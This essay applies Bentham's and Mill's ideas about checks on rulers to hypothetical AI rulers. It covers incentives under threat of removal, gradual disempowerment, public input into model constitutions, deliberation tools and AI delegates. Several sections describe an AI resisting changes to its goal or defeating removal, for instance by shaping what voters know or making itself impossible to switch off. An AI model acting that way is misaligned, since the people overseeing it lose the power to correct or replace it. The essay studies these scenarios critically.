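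Low pay weakens the threat of removal. If a pay cut lowers the value of office from 100 to 60, an added risk of 0.2 gives the ruler an expected loss of only 12, and he will misrule for a gain of 15. Bentham could answer that punishment can restore the threat. If a ruler removed for misrule also suffers a punishment worth 30 to him, his expected loss is 0.2 × 90, or 18, which is more than he would gain. Bentham also thought that the pleasure someone takes in a job is a good sign of fitness for it, and an official who enjoys his work may value his post even when it pays badly.

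A ruler that places no value on office and cannot suffer has nothing to lose, so the threat of removal cannot outweigh even the smallest gain from misrule, however certain removal is. If it gains nothing from misrule either, it may govern well, but it may still overlook people, as the AI that built its clinic in the city did. Malcolm's argument for universal suffrage relies on rulers having a motive to court voters, which this ruler would also lack.

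For an AI with a settled goal, the value of staying in office would probably depend on its successor. An AI that wanted only to cut waiting times would lose nothing if people replaced it with a copy, which would go on cutting them, but it would lose a great deal if its successor had a different goal. The threat of removal would therefore be strongest when people planned to change the ruler's goal, which is also when the AI would have most reason to resist.

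### Replacing a ruler that does not care

Removal can also work as selection. Voters who dismiss a bad ruler may get a better one, whatever the old ruler wanted or feared.

Suppose half of the AI systems a country could appoint would govern badly. Each year the voters have an 80% chance of recognising and dismissing a bad ruler, never dismiss a good one, and choose any replacement at random. The first ruler has a 50% chance of being bad. The chance falls to 30% in the second year and 18% in the third, although no ruler has changed its behaviour to stay in office.

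Selection works only if voters can recognise bad government and better candidates are available. If every available AI system came from the same company and had the same fault, replacing one with another would not remove the fault. Selection also works only after a ruler has done harm. A later government can repeal a bad tax, but some harm is permanent, such as deaths caused by closing a clinic.

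The two uses of removal can also conflict. A ruler with bad aims that wants to stay in office will govern well while voters are watching, so they have no reason to replace it. Voters benefit while the threat of removal lasts, but they may also come to trust the ruler with powers that let it escape that threat. A bad ruler that did not care about staying in office would not bother to hide its faults, so voters could identify it more easily.

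### Would an AI yield to the threat or defeat it?

A ruler that values office can keep it by governing well or by making itself impossible to remove. Human rulers have often chosen the second, by rigging elections or jailing their rivals. The same desire to keep office that makes them fear elections can also give them a reason to abolish elections.

Suppose a ruler values office at 100 and can gain 15 by misrule. Voters sometimes dismiss good rulers too, so he has a 10% chance of losing office even if he governs well, which makes governing well worth 90 to him. If misrule raises the chance of removal to 30%, it is worth 70 plus 15, or 85, so he governs well. But if he abolished elections, he could keep both the office and the gain, worth 115, which is 25 more than governing well. He would do this if his expected losses from the attempt, including the risk of failure, were less than 25. For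 a ruler who valued office at 1,000, the limit would be 115.

The threat of removal works better on a ruler who values office more, as long as elections are secure, but such a ruler will also do more to get rid of elections. An AI might be able to avoid removal by subtler means than cancelling an election. It could influence what voters knew about its record, or arrange the electricity supply so that nobody else could run it. People might then still have the right to switch it off but be afraid to use it.

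Theoretical arguments that AI systems would seek to keep power are weaker than they first appear, so it is possible that an AI ruler would simply step down. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers how people might get an AI far more capable than themselves to accept correction:

1. The AI might want to accept limits on its power. But getting it to want this is part of the problem of alignment, which researchers would first have to solve.
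2. Engineers might design it so that it could not resist, however clever it was. Nobody has shown how to do this for such a system.
3. It might be too weak to resist. This contradicts the assumption that it is far more capable than people.
4. It might work out for itself that it governs better when people trust it, and accept correction for that reason.

The third possibility deserves more attention outside Rost's extreme case. An AI could decide benefit claims for a whole country without being able to defend its power supply. Removing it would be physically easy, but running the benefits office without it the next day would be hard.

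Rost compares an AI that accepts correction with Cincinnatus. In the traditional story, the Romans made him dictator during a war in 458 BC. He won within sixteen days and resigned, though the law allowed him six months. Rost thinks this arrangement worked because the dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to give up power, and would have suffered if he had refused. Those conditions did not protect Rome forever. Julius Caesar later held the same office for life.

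### What gives people the power to remove anyone?

A president who loses an election leaves because soldiers and officials would stop obeying him if he stayed. Bentham saw that removal ultimately depends on their refusal to obey. Schofield quotes his view that a good government lets people communicate freely partly to preserve "every facility for eventual resistance".

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might lose this power without any AI trying to take it. The paper uses "alignment" for societies as well as AI systems, so an economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep it aligned partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and striking. But they also influence it without trying, because no economy or state has ever been able to run without human labour and thought. We easily miss this influence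 because we have never seen a society without it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the influence to shrink in stages, each of which makes the next more likely:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, because competitors who do so can work faster and more cheaply.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and with them people's power as consumers. In the United States, pay has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%.
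3. The state comes to live mainly on taxes from AI profits, so it has little incentive to give citizens representation.
4. Companies that profit from AI use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people.

At first people might live comfortably on investments or government payments while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Later they might be unable to afford land or energy, because AI systems could outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. Making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the designers would face the same competition.

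James Mill expected unchecked rulers to terrorise people into obedience. A ruler with machines to do the work would have less reason to do that, but also less reason to feed people.

One objection is that earlier machines also destroyed jobs, and workers found others. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, while AI may outperform people at nearly all mental work. That is a prediction, and people would keep some influence if employers still needed them as nurses or builders. Another objection is that people would notice what was happening and stop it, but in the fourth stage, the money from AI could pay for persuading them not to.

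Rulers can also need people's labour and still treat them terribly, as the West Indian slaveholders did. Workers get their protection from being able to withhold their labour, as strikers do. This objection narrows the argument without refuting it, because people whose labour nobody needs gain no protection by withholding it.

Pensioners are harder for Kulveit and colleagues to explain. Most do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. This suggests that votes can protect people even when the economy doesn't need their work. But pensioners live in countries where other people count the ballots and serve in the army. If machines did those jobs too, a ruler who ignored an election might still have the obedience he needed to stay in power.

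The closest existing comparison is rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other natural resources instead of taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the tokens (small pieces of text) that AI systems process, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where oil has made many citizens well off. But Saudis can't vote out their king, which fits the narrower claim that a state with its own income has little reason to give people representation.

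Norway also has a lot of oil, and it has remained a democracy. It already had free elections and strong trade unions when it found the oil, and its government still taxes wages. This suggests that a country could keep control of a government with other sources of income if its institutions were already strong. *Position* makes a similar point about timing and urges governments to pass a token tax before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. The tax could fund an income for people, but the state would then depend on AI for its money, and people would still need some way to make the state keep paying them.

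### Checks that fail together

People also need to know when to remove a ruler. Rost argues that knowing this could become impossible if an AI ruler were far more capable than its overseers, even if it sincerely tried to do its job and the constitution limited its authority to a few areas.

His example of a well-supervised institution is a central bank. It publishes the minutes of its meetings, its governor has to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace the governor when the term ends. These checks are largely independent, so if the minutes are vague, legislators can still question the governor, and if the governor is evasive, they can still see whether prices are rising.

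Rost thinks all three checks depend on overseers who can judge the bank's work for themselves. Legislators and their economists can do that. If they could not, they would not understand the minutes, tell a good answer from a bad one or know when to replace the governor. All three checks would fail at the same time, so none could make up for another's failure as before.

Whether checks fail independently could make a large difference. If each of three checks misses one misdeed in five, and they fail independently, about 8 misdeeds in 1,000 escape all three. If the checks always miss the same misdeeds, 200 in 1,000 escape, even though the country still has three checks on paper.

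Bentham's securities have the same weakness, because publicity, the Public Opinion Tribunal and annual elections all need a public that can recognise misrule. Rost says that nobody has examined the assumption of rough equality between rulers and ruled because it has always held. But Bentham worried about a very similar problem, which he called delusion. He thought that rulers used crowns, titles, priests and unintelligible law to persuade people that the powerful were also wise. A deluded public would misread the accounts and re-elect the people who had falsified them. Bentham expected education and a free press to cure this, and he thought a labourer could learn to read in two or three months of spare time. That hope makes less sense if nobody can understand the ruler's reasoning.

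Rost therefore distinguishes opaque systems from incomprehensible ones. A system may be opaque because we lack the tools to inspect it, or because its owner keeps it secret, as with COMPAS, a program American courts have used to predict whether offenders will commit more crimes. Better tools or disclosure could remove this opacity. A system is incomprehensible when people could not follow its reasoning even if they saw every step.

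People might still judge an incomprehensible ruler by its results, since they can notice that the taps have run dry without following its reasoning. Rost accepts that this is the most promising defence of AI government. He replies that such a ruler could influence the measures people judged it by, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures captured what people cared about. This reply is weak for failures people can see for themselves, such as dry taps, but stronger for slow harms, such as a reservoir that will be empty in thirty years.

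Rost's conclusion partly follows from his definitions. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the ruler well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks fail by definition when the gap is radical. He doesn't show that any actual system is that far beyond its overseers. The useful warning is that people should not treat three checks as independent if they all depend on the same few experts.

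### Freedom on sufferance

An AI ruler might choose to obey public opinion even though nobody could force it to. Mill's tolerant despot has the same choice and faces a permanent quarrel with his people if he defies them.

Mill thought the quarrel between a despot and his subjects could have "but one possible ending". The despot would have to accept the limits of a constitutional king or lose his place to someone who would. Mill's confidence makes sense if the ruler needs soldiers and taxpayers, but a ruler that needed nothing from its subjects could let the quarrel go on indefinitely.

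Mill thought the despot's subjects could never forget that they held their freedom "on sufferance", even if the despot always gave way. He called them legally slaves, though their master was prudent or indulgent.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, makes almost the same objection to a benevolent superintelligence. He starts from Marvin Minsky's remark that, if we were lucky, computers in control of the world might keep us as pets. Sparrow argues that a pet with a kind owner still isn't free. He borrows the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, in which one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests, even if he never interferes.

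Sparrow argues that a free people must be able to reject a government's reasons and, in the last resort, overthrow it. For Sparrow, it is not enough that a friendly AI could ask people what they wanted and then do it. Writers on superintelligence usually assume that it could defeat any attempt to overthrow it, so people would be relying on its continued wish to serve them.

Some of these writers hope to guarantee that the AI will never want to harm people. Sparrow argues that people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. To preserve their freedom, its designers would have to make it unable to act against them, and he doubts that anyone could do this to a superintelligence. He also points out that if the designers had misunderstood people's interests, fixing the AI's motives would make the mistake permanent. Bentham similarly wanted to make human officials "unable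 to do wrong, yet sufficiently able to do right", and he called this the great difficulty.

Soldiers can refuse orders, and their generals know it, but an AI that controlled its own weapons would not have to worry about mutiny. Without that difference, Sparrow's standard may seem too strict, since most armies could overpower the civilians they defend, and we don't usually call those civilians slaves. It is harder to decide how much freedom is worth. Sparrow thinks that a real risk of superintelligence is a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it, but someone with a disease that only such an AI could cure might prefer living as its pet to going without the cure.

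Lazar's objection in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) is less absolute and applies to systems already in use. He thinks we should ask what power is for, how people exercise it and who has the right to do so. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Google and Apple decided how far contact-tracing apps on their phones would protect privacy at the expense of tracing infections. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar thinks the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

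On this view, the good an AI does may sometimes outweigh the objections to its power but cannot fully answer them. A full answer requires that the people subject to that power have authorised it and can understand and challenge the AI's decisions. It also requires that someone can review the AI's conduct and dismiss it for persistent wrongdoing.

Lazar therefore gives a reason to want the power to remove a ruler that doesn't depend on whether the ruler fears removal. An AI that didn't care about holding office could still govern legitimately if people had chosen it and could dismiss it. Sparrow would also ask what people could do if the AI refused to go.

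## What could represent people under AI rule?

People who can dismiss their ruler may still have no say in what the ruler does from day to day. Mill wanted everyone to have a share in power, and in *Considerations on Representative Government* he designed a system to provide this without letting any one class take over.

### Mill's balance of classes

Mill's plan for balancing labourers and employers relied on the few members of each class who would put justice before their class's interest. If the two classes had about the same number of seats, these few would decide the outcome whenever the classes disagreed.

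Suppose a chamber has 50 employers and 50 labourers, and 10 members of each class are impartial. If the employers demand something unjust, 40 of them vote for it. The 10 impartial employers and all 50 labourers vote against it, so it fails by 60 to 40. If either class makes a just demand, all 50 of its members and the 10 impartial members of the other class vote for it, so it passes by 60 to 40.

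The classes do not have to be exactly equal. The table shows what happens to an unjust demand by labourers as they gain more of the 100 seats, if a fifth of them are always impartial.

| Labourers' seats | Impartial labourers | Votes for the unjust demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 40 | Fails |
| 60 | 12 | 48 | Fails |
| 65 | 13 | 52 | Passes |

Mill gave no evidence of how many impartial members to expect. If there were none, every dispute in a chamber split equally between the two classes would end in a tie, and just demands would fail along with unjust ones. He also said that the division into two classes suited only countries without strong hostility between races, languages or nationalities.

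Giving everyone a vote does not guarantee fair representation. If every member of a parliament wins 51% of the local vote, and 51% of members pass a law, they may speak for only 26% of voters. Mill therefore supported a plan for proportional representation by Thomas Hare, an English lawyer:

1. Officials divide the number of voters by the number of seats. The result is the quota of votes that a candidate needs.
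2. Voters rank candidates from anywhere in the country.
3. Once a candidate has reached the quota, any further votes for that candidate go to the next name on those ballots.
4. Votes for a candidate who cannot reach the quota also go to the next name.

With a million voters and 100 seats, the quota is 10,000 votes. If 30,000 blind voters were spread evenly across the country, they would make up 3% of every district and could not win any district alone. Under Hare's plan, they could elect three members. The 2,000 people in the valley that lost its clinic to the city would still need 8,000 votes from elsewhere to elect one.

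Mill also wanted a literacy test, in which people registering to vote would have to copy an English sentence and do a sum in front of the registrar. He wanted the test to be simple and public because he thought it better to give the vote to everyone or to nobody than to let an official choose who got it. Officials in the American South later abused literacy tests in much the way he feared.

Mill wanted educated people to have extra votes, but never enough to outvote everyone else, and he would have let the poorest person earn them by passing an examination. He thought the best position for any class was to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". His limit would prevent an AI wiser than any citizen from outvoting them all, even though its wisdom might seem to deserve more votes than any one citizen has.

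Mill's scheme suggests three questions about anything that might represent people under AI rule. Do the people speak for themselves? Does what they say bind the ruler? Can they withdraw their consent?

### Public input into an AI's rules

AI companies have begun asking the public what rules their models should follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a training method called Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution, and train the model to prefer answers that fit them.

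Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had members of the public supply the principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements, to say how a chatbot should behave. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training could not satisfy, which left 275. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so.

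The researchers then used the voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups, and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Suppose that group A contains 70% of the participants, and that 99% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement. About 87% of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.59, so it misses the cut-off.

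*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process "a kind of rule by the majority", which is not quite right because the larger group could not impose a principle that most of the smaller group rejected. But the method protects only the groups that the sorting identifies. Blind people might be divided between the two groups, and a principle that harmed them could still score well. The method also leaves out whatever the groups disagree about, which is often where people most need representation.

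In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley objects to the idea that models should reflect the majority's values. He imagines a town, 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, that votes on whether its Muslims may build a mosque. The majority would probably refuse. He also cites a poll in which more Americans had a positive than a negative opinion of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, and he is glad that the main chatbots do not reflect that opinion.

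Huang and colleagues' scoring addresses only half of this objection. With Catholics and Muslims as the two groups, it would stop the Catholics from imposing a principle the Muslims rejected, but it would also give a proposal to build the mosque a score close to zero. The Muslims need a right to build it that doesn't depend on their neighbours' approval.

Huang and colleagues tested what difference the public's principles made by training two models that were identical except for their constitutions. The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's but put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on it did about as well as the other in language and mathematics, and showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused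 to answer.

The public's model matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every political group. The researchers think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion. People may want a chatbot to be impartial even if they aren't impartial themselves.

It is hard to say how closely the model followed its constitution, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that earlier research had not investigated how far a model follows any particular principle. Huang and colleagues also left the model to settle conflicts between principles. If one principle protects free speech and another forbids racist remarks, the model decides which matters more in each case. Mill wanted people's representatives to argue about such conflicts.

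The participants could not make Anthropic use their constitution. Anthropic later gave its Claude 3 models a principle on respect for disability rights that came from the exercise, but it could have adopted none.

OpenAI consulted people more widely but gave them no more power. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. The participants did not read the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

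A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The agreement may be due as much to GPT-5 as to the Model Spec, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 on data related to human preferences.

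Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside as impractical or contrary to its principles. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It had some reason not to adopt everything, since people judging single answers may not have considered whether a permissive rule would let somebody manipulate the public on a large scale. Mill might have agreed that experts should turn people's wishes into rules, but he would have let elected representatives reject the result.

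OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such consultation as a way "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. But people who can only make suggestions do not control its behavior, and OpenAI can stop consulting them.

Google once did something similar with an ethics board, according to an interview Masley quotes with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind. Google appointed nine outsiders, who had no legal power to block a technology and could examine only what the company showed them. Campaigners objected to a conservative member, several members left, and the board collapsed within a week. Suleyman said the company then asked why it should bother. Elected parliaments have worse quarrels, but a minister normally cannot abolish parliament because of them.

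*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri 2024) proposes giving public input legal force. Citizens would help write an AI constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations. Developers would have to use it to train every frontier model operating in the country, whether run by the government or a private company. Abiri argues that a company that writes its AI's constitution itself is asking the public to trust it with political choices that belong to the public.

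Abiri calls his plan a thought experiment and assumes that Constitutional AI works as its developers claim. He also accepts that publishing a model's principles does little to explain its individual decisions. If an AI refused a woman a disability benefit, she could read the principle about disabled people and still not learn why it had turned her down. His plan includes AI courts, and she would need one that could overturn the decision.

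Of the proposals for public input, Abiri's comes closest to binding an AI ruler. Citizens could withdraw their consent only if they could amend the constitution and if the state could still enforce it against the AI.

### AI-assisted deliberation

Nobody can write rules in advance for every question a government will face. Some researchers therefore use AI to help people work out a shared position on new questions as they arise. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a trial of the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who thought that political decisions draw their legitimacy from free argument among citizens. It works as follows:

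1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model writes several statements that might express what the group has in common.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the statements, and the system chooses the one with the best overall support.
4. The members criticise that statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a better one.

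The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. Unlike the simulated voters in Brennan's proposal, they could read what the AI had written on their behalf and object to it.

The groups were small, with about five members on average. Revel and Pénigaud point out that predicting each person's preferences separately becomes impractical with large numbers. Another experiment, Generative Social Choice, included 100 people, but its designers split them into groups of at most 20 because the model could process only a limited amount of text at once. Newer models can process much more, but they may not give each of ten thousand opinions the same attention.

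Revel and Pénigaud compare such systems with citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people meet to study an issue and recommend a policy. Usually only about 8% to 13% of the people invited to an assembly accept. An AI could include many more people, in their own languages, and confident speakers could not dominate the others. But members of an assembly may meet over a period of up to nine months, and they come to act as a group that takes responsibility for its proposals. People who each type an opinion into a machine do not become such a group.

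The organisers of an assembly choose its experts and frame its questions. Revel and Pénigaud think AI could give participants more freedom from such gatekeepers. This seems optimistic, because whoever trains the model and writes its instructions can also frame the question. Revel works at Meta, which develops such models, though both writers are critical of them. They suggest testing whether the models' summaries exaggerate the majority's view by giving the models deliberately lopsided sets of opinions.

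They would not let an AI's summary bind a government, partly because it is harder to check than an election. Everybody can understand that each person has one vote and that officials add up the votes, but nobody can verify in the same way that a model has given each person's opinion equal weight. A binding summary would also shift power to the model that wrote it, while a ruler could ignore a summary that was only advice. One solution is to have an AI write the summary and then hold an ordinary vote on whether to adopt it.

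Looking for common ground also leaves out much of politics, and a vote would not change that. Strikers may understand their employer perfectly well and still want some of his money. He may listen to them because they belong to a union that can stop work again next year. Unlike a group that meets for one weekend, parties and unions last long enough to keep their promises and punish broken ones, so they can make bargains and accept a defeat in the hope of winning next time.

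David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes a slower process, in which Americans argued for about ten years over the formula for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first but had to include patients and donor families. Most of those involved could accept the final formula, though not everyone was happy with it. An AI might have suggested the same compromise in an afternoon, but then the patients and doctors would not have learned why the others disagreed.

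### A delegate for every citizen

Few citizens have time to follow everything a government does. A personal AI delegate could follow it for them. Each person would tell their delegate about their life and opinions, and it would argue or vote on their behalf, perhaps thousands of times a year. A ruler would then find it hard to overlook people who were too busy to write in.

The idea is largely untested. The closest evidence comes from simulations of survey answers, which still make many mistakes. A delegate would also have to vote on questions its owner had never considered. If it voted 5,000 times a year and got one vote in ten wrong, it would cast 500 votes that its owner would have opposed, and the owner would have to check its votes to find them.

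Delegates that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so these mistakes probably wouldn't cancel out. This could upset Mill's balance even if every citizen had a delegate.

Suppose AI delegates fill all 100 seats in Mill's chamber, and the employers' delegates make an unjust demand. The 40 partial delegates on the employers' side vote for it, so it needs 11 votes from the 20 impartial delegates to pass. Each impartial delegate has a 30% chance of mistaking the demand for a just one.

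| How the 20 impartial delegates judge | Chance that the unjust demand passes |
|---|---|
| Independently of one another | About 2% |
| All alike, because they share a model | 30% |

Each delegate is equally reliable in both cases, but delegates that share a model are all wrong together, and the demand passes by 60 to 40. The labourers' partial delegates could also fail them, because if their model misunderstood strikes, the delegates in all 50 of the labourers' seats would argue badly for the strikers.

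Citizens could presumably dismiss their AI delegates, but a replacement built on the same model would lean the same way, and one from another company might not differ much. A company could also change how millions of delegates voted by updating its model. Richer citizens might buy delegates that argued better, and Mill thought wealth was a poor reason to give anyone more votes.

The safest delegate might be one that advised its owner but didn't vote. For example, it could tell its owner that the government planned to close a local clinic, explain the arguments and help write an objection. The owner would still have to decide what to say, and would get some of the practice in public affairs that Mill thought people needed.

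### Rival AI systems

Mill thought that "conflicting influences are required to keep one another alive and efficient". A government could try to create such a conflict between AI systems, for example by having one write the budget and another check it for mistakes. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one.

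When AI systems debate a decision and a person judges the debate, the systems are advisers and the person still rules. If another AI is the judge, the people affected by the decision have no voice, however hard the systems argue.

Rivals also check each other only where they want different things. Suppose one AI runs the hospitals and another runs the railways, and they share a budget of 100. Each receives a score for its own department, so it has a reason to expose waste in the other's and claim the money. But if the government raised taxes to increase the budget to 120, both could gain, so neither would have a reason to object on behalf of the taxpayers. James Mill thought that kings and nobles would combine against the people in much the same way.

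The government could add a third AI to represent taxpayers. Somebody would still have to tell it what taxpayers wanted, and taxpayers would need a way to replace it if it represented them badly. Mill's balance was between classes of citizens, who could do both themselves through elections.

### AI drafts and an elected body decides

The arrangement closest to Mill's proposal would have an AI draft laws and an elected assembly decide whether to pass them. Mill thought a large assembly was as unfit to write laws as to run government departments. Every clause has to fit with the rest of the bill and with existing law, but members of Parliament amended bills one clause at a time. They cut essential parts and added others to satisfy a private interest or a colleague who threatened to cause delay.

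Mill proposed that a Commission of Legislation, with no more members than a cabinet, should draft the laws. Parliament could order it to write a bill for a particular purpose, and the commissioners would have to obey or resign. Parliament could then pass the bill, reject it or send it back, but could not alter the text. Commissioners would serve for five years, and the two Houses could have them removed earlier for misconduct or for refusing to draft a bill.

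Mill wanted the assembly to watch the government, make it explain itself and dismiss ministers who abused their trust. He also wanted everyone to be able to find someone there who could express their views as well as they could themselves, in front of people who disagreed. Even people who lost the argument could then see that others had heard them. He rejected the complaint that parliaments only talk.

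An AI could take over the commission's work without much change to this plan. It might be better than any lawyer at checking a new clause against all existing law. It could also return a revised bill within minutes, so members would lose little by sending a bill back instead of amending it themselves. Every five years, Parliament could decide whether to keep or replace the AI.

On paper, this arrangement satisfies all three conditions. Voters choose representatives to speak for them, no bill becomes law without the representatives' consent, and voters can replace them at the next election. Voters have a less direct voice than a personal delegate might give them, but they can see how their representative voted and ask why.

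Members need time to understand what they are approving. An assembly that sits for eight hours a day, 150 days a year, has 1,200 hours. It could spend 12 hours on each of 100 bills, but only about 14 minutes on each of 5,000. If members approved most of the bills without reading them, the AI would in effect be making the law. The assembly could prevent this by limiting how many bills the AI may submit.

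The drafter can also influence a decision by leaving options out. Suppose it offers three ways to reform pensions but omits a fourth that would be much better for miners, who tend to fall ill before retirement age. Parliament could order a bill for the fourth option, but only if somebody there thought of it. A member elected by miners would be more likely to think of it.

Mill complained that the ministers who defended a bill in Parliament had often not written it and had only crammed the arguments for it. An AI could answer questions about its own draft. But it might defend a bad bill as convincingly as a good one, so members would need advisers who did not depend on it. A rival AI could make the case against the bill, while members would still make the decision.

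Mill also thought that governments of trained officials tend to fail through routine, because officials keep applying rules after forgetting what they were for. His example of the remedy was Rowland Hill, who reformed Britain's postal service despite the Post Office's resistance. Mill believed Hill succeeded only because a popular government put him inside the Post Office and made it obey him. An AI trained on existing law might have spent years drafting excellent amendments to the old postal charges, but an outsider would still have had to propose the penny stamp, and Parliament would have had to order a bill for it.
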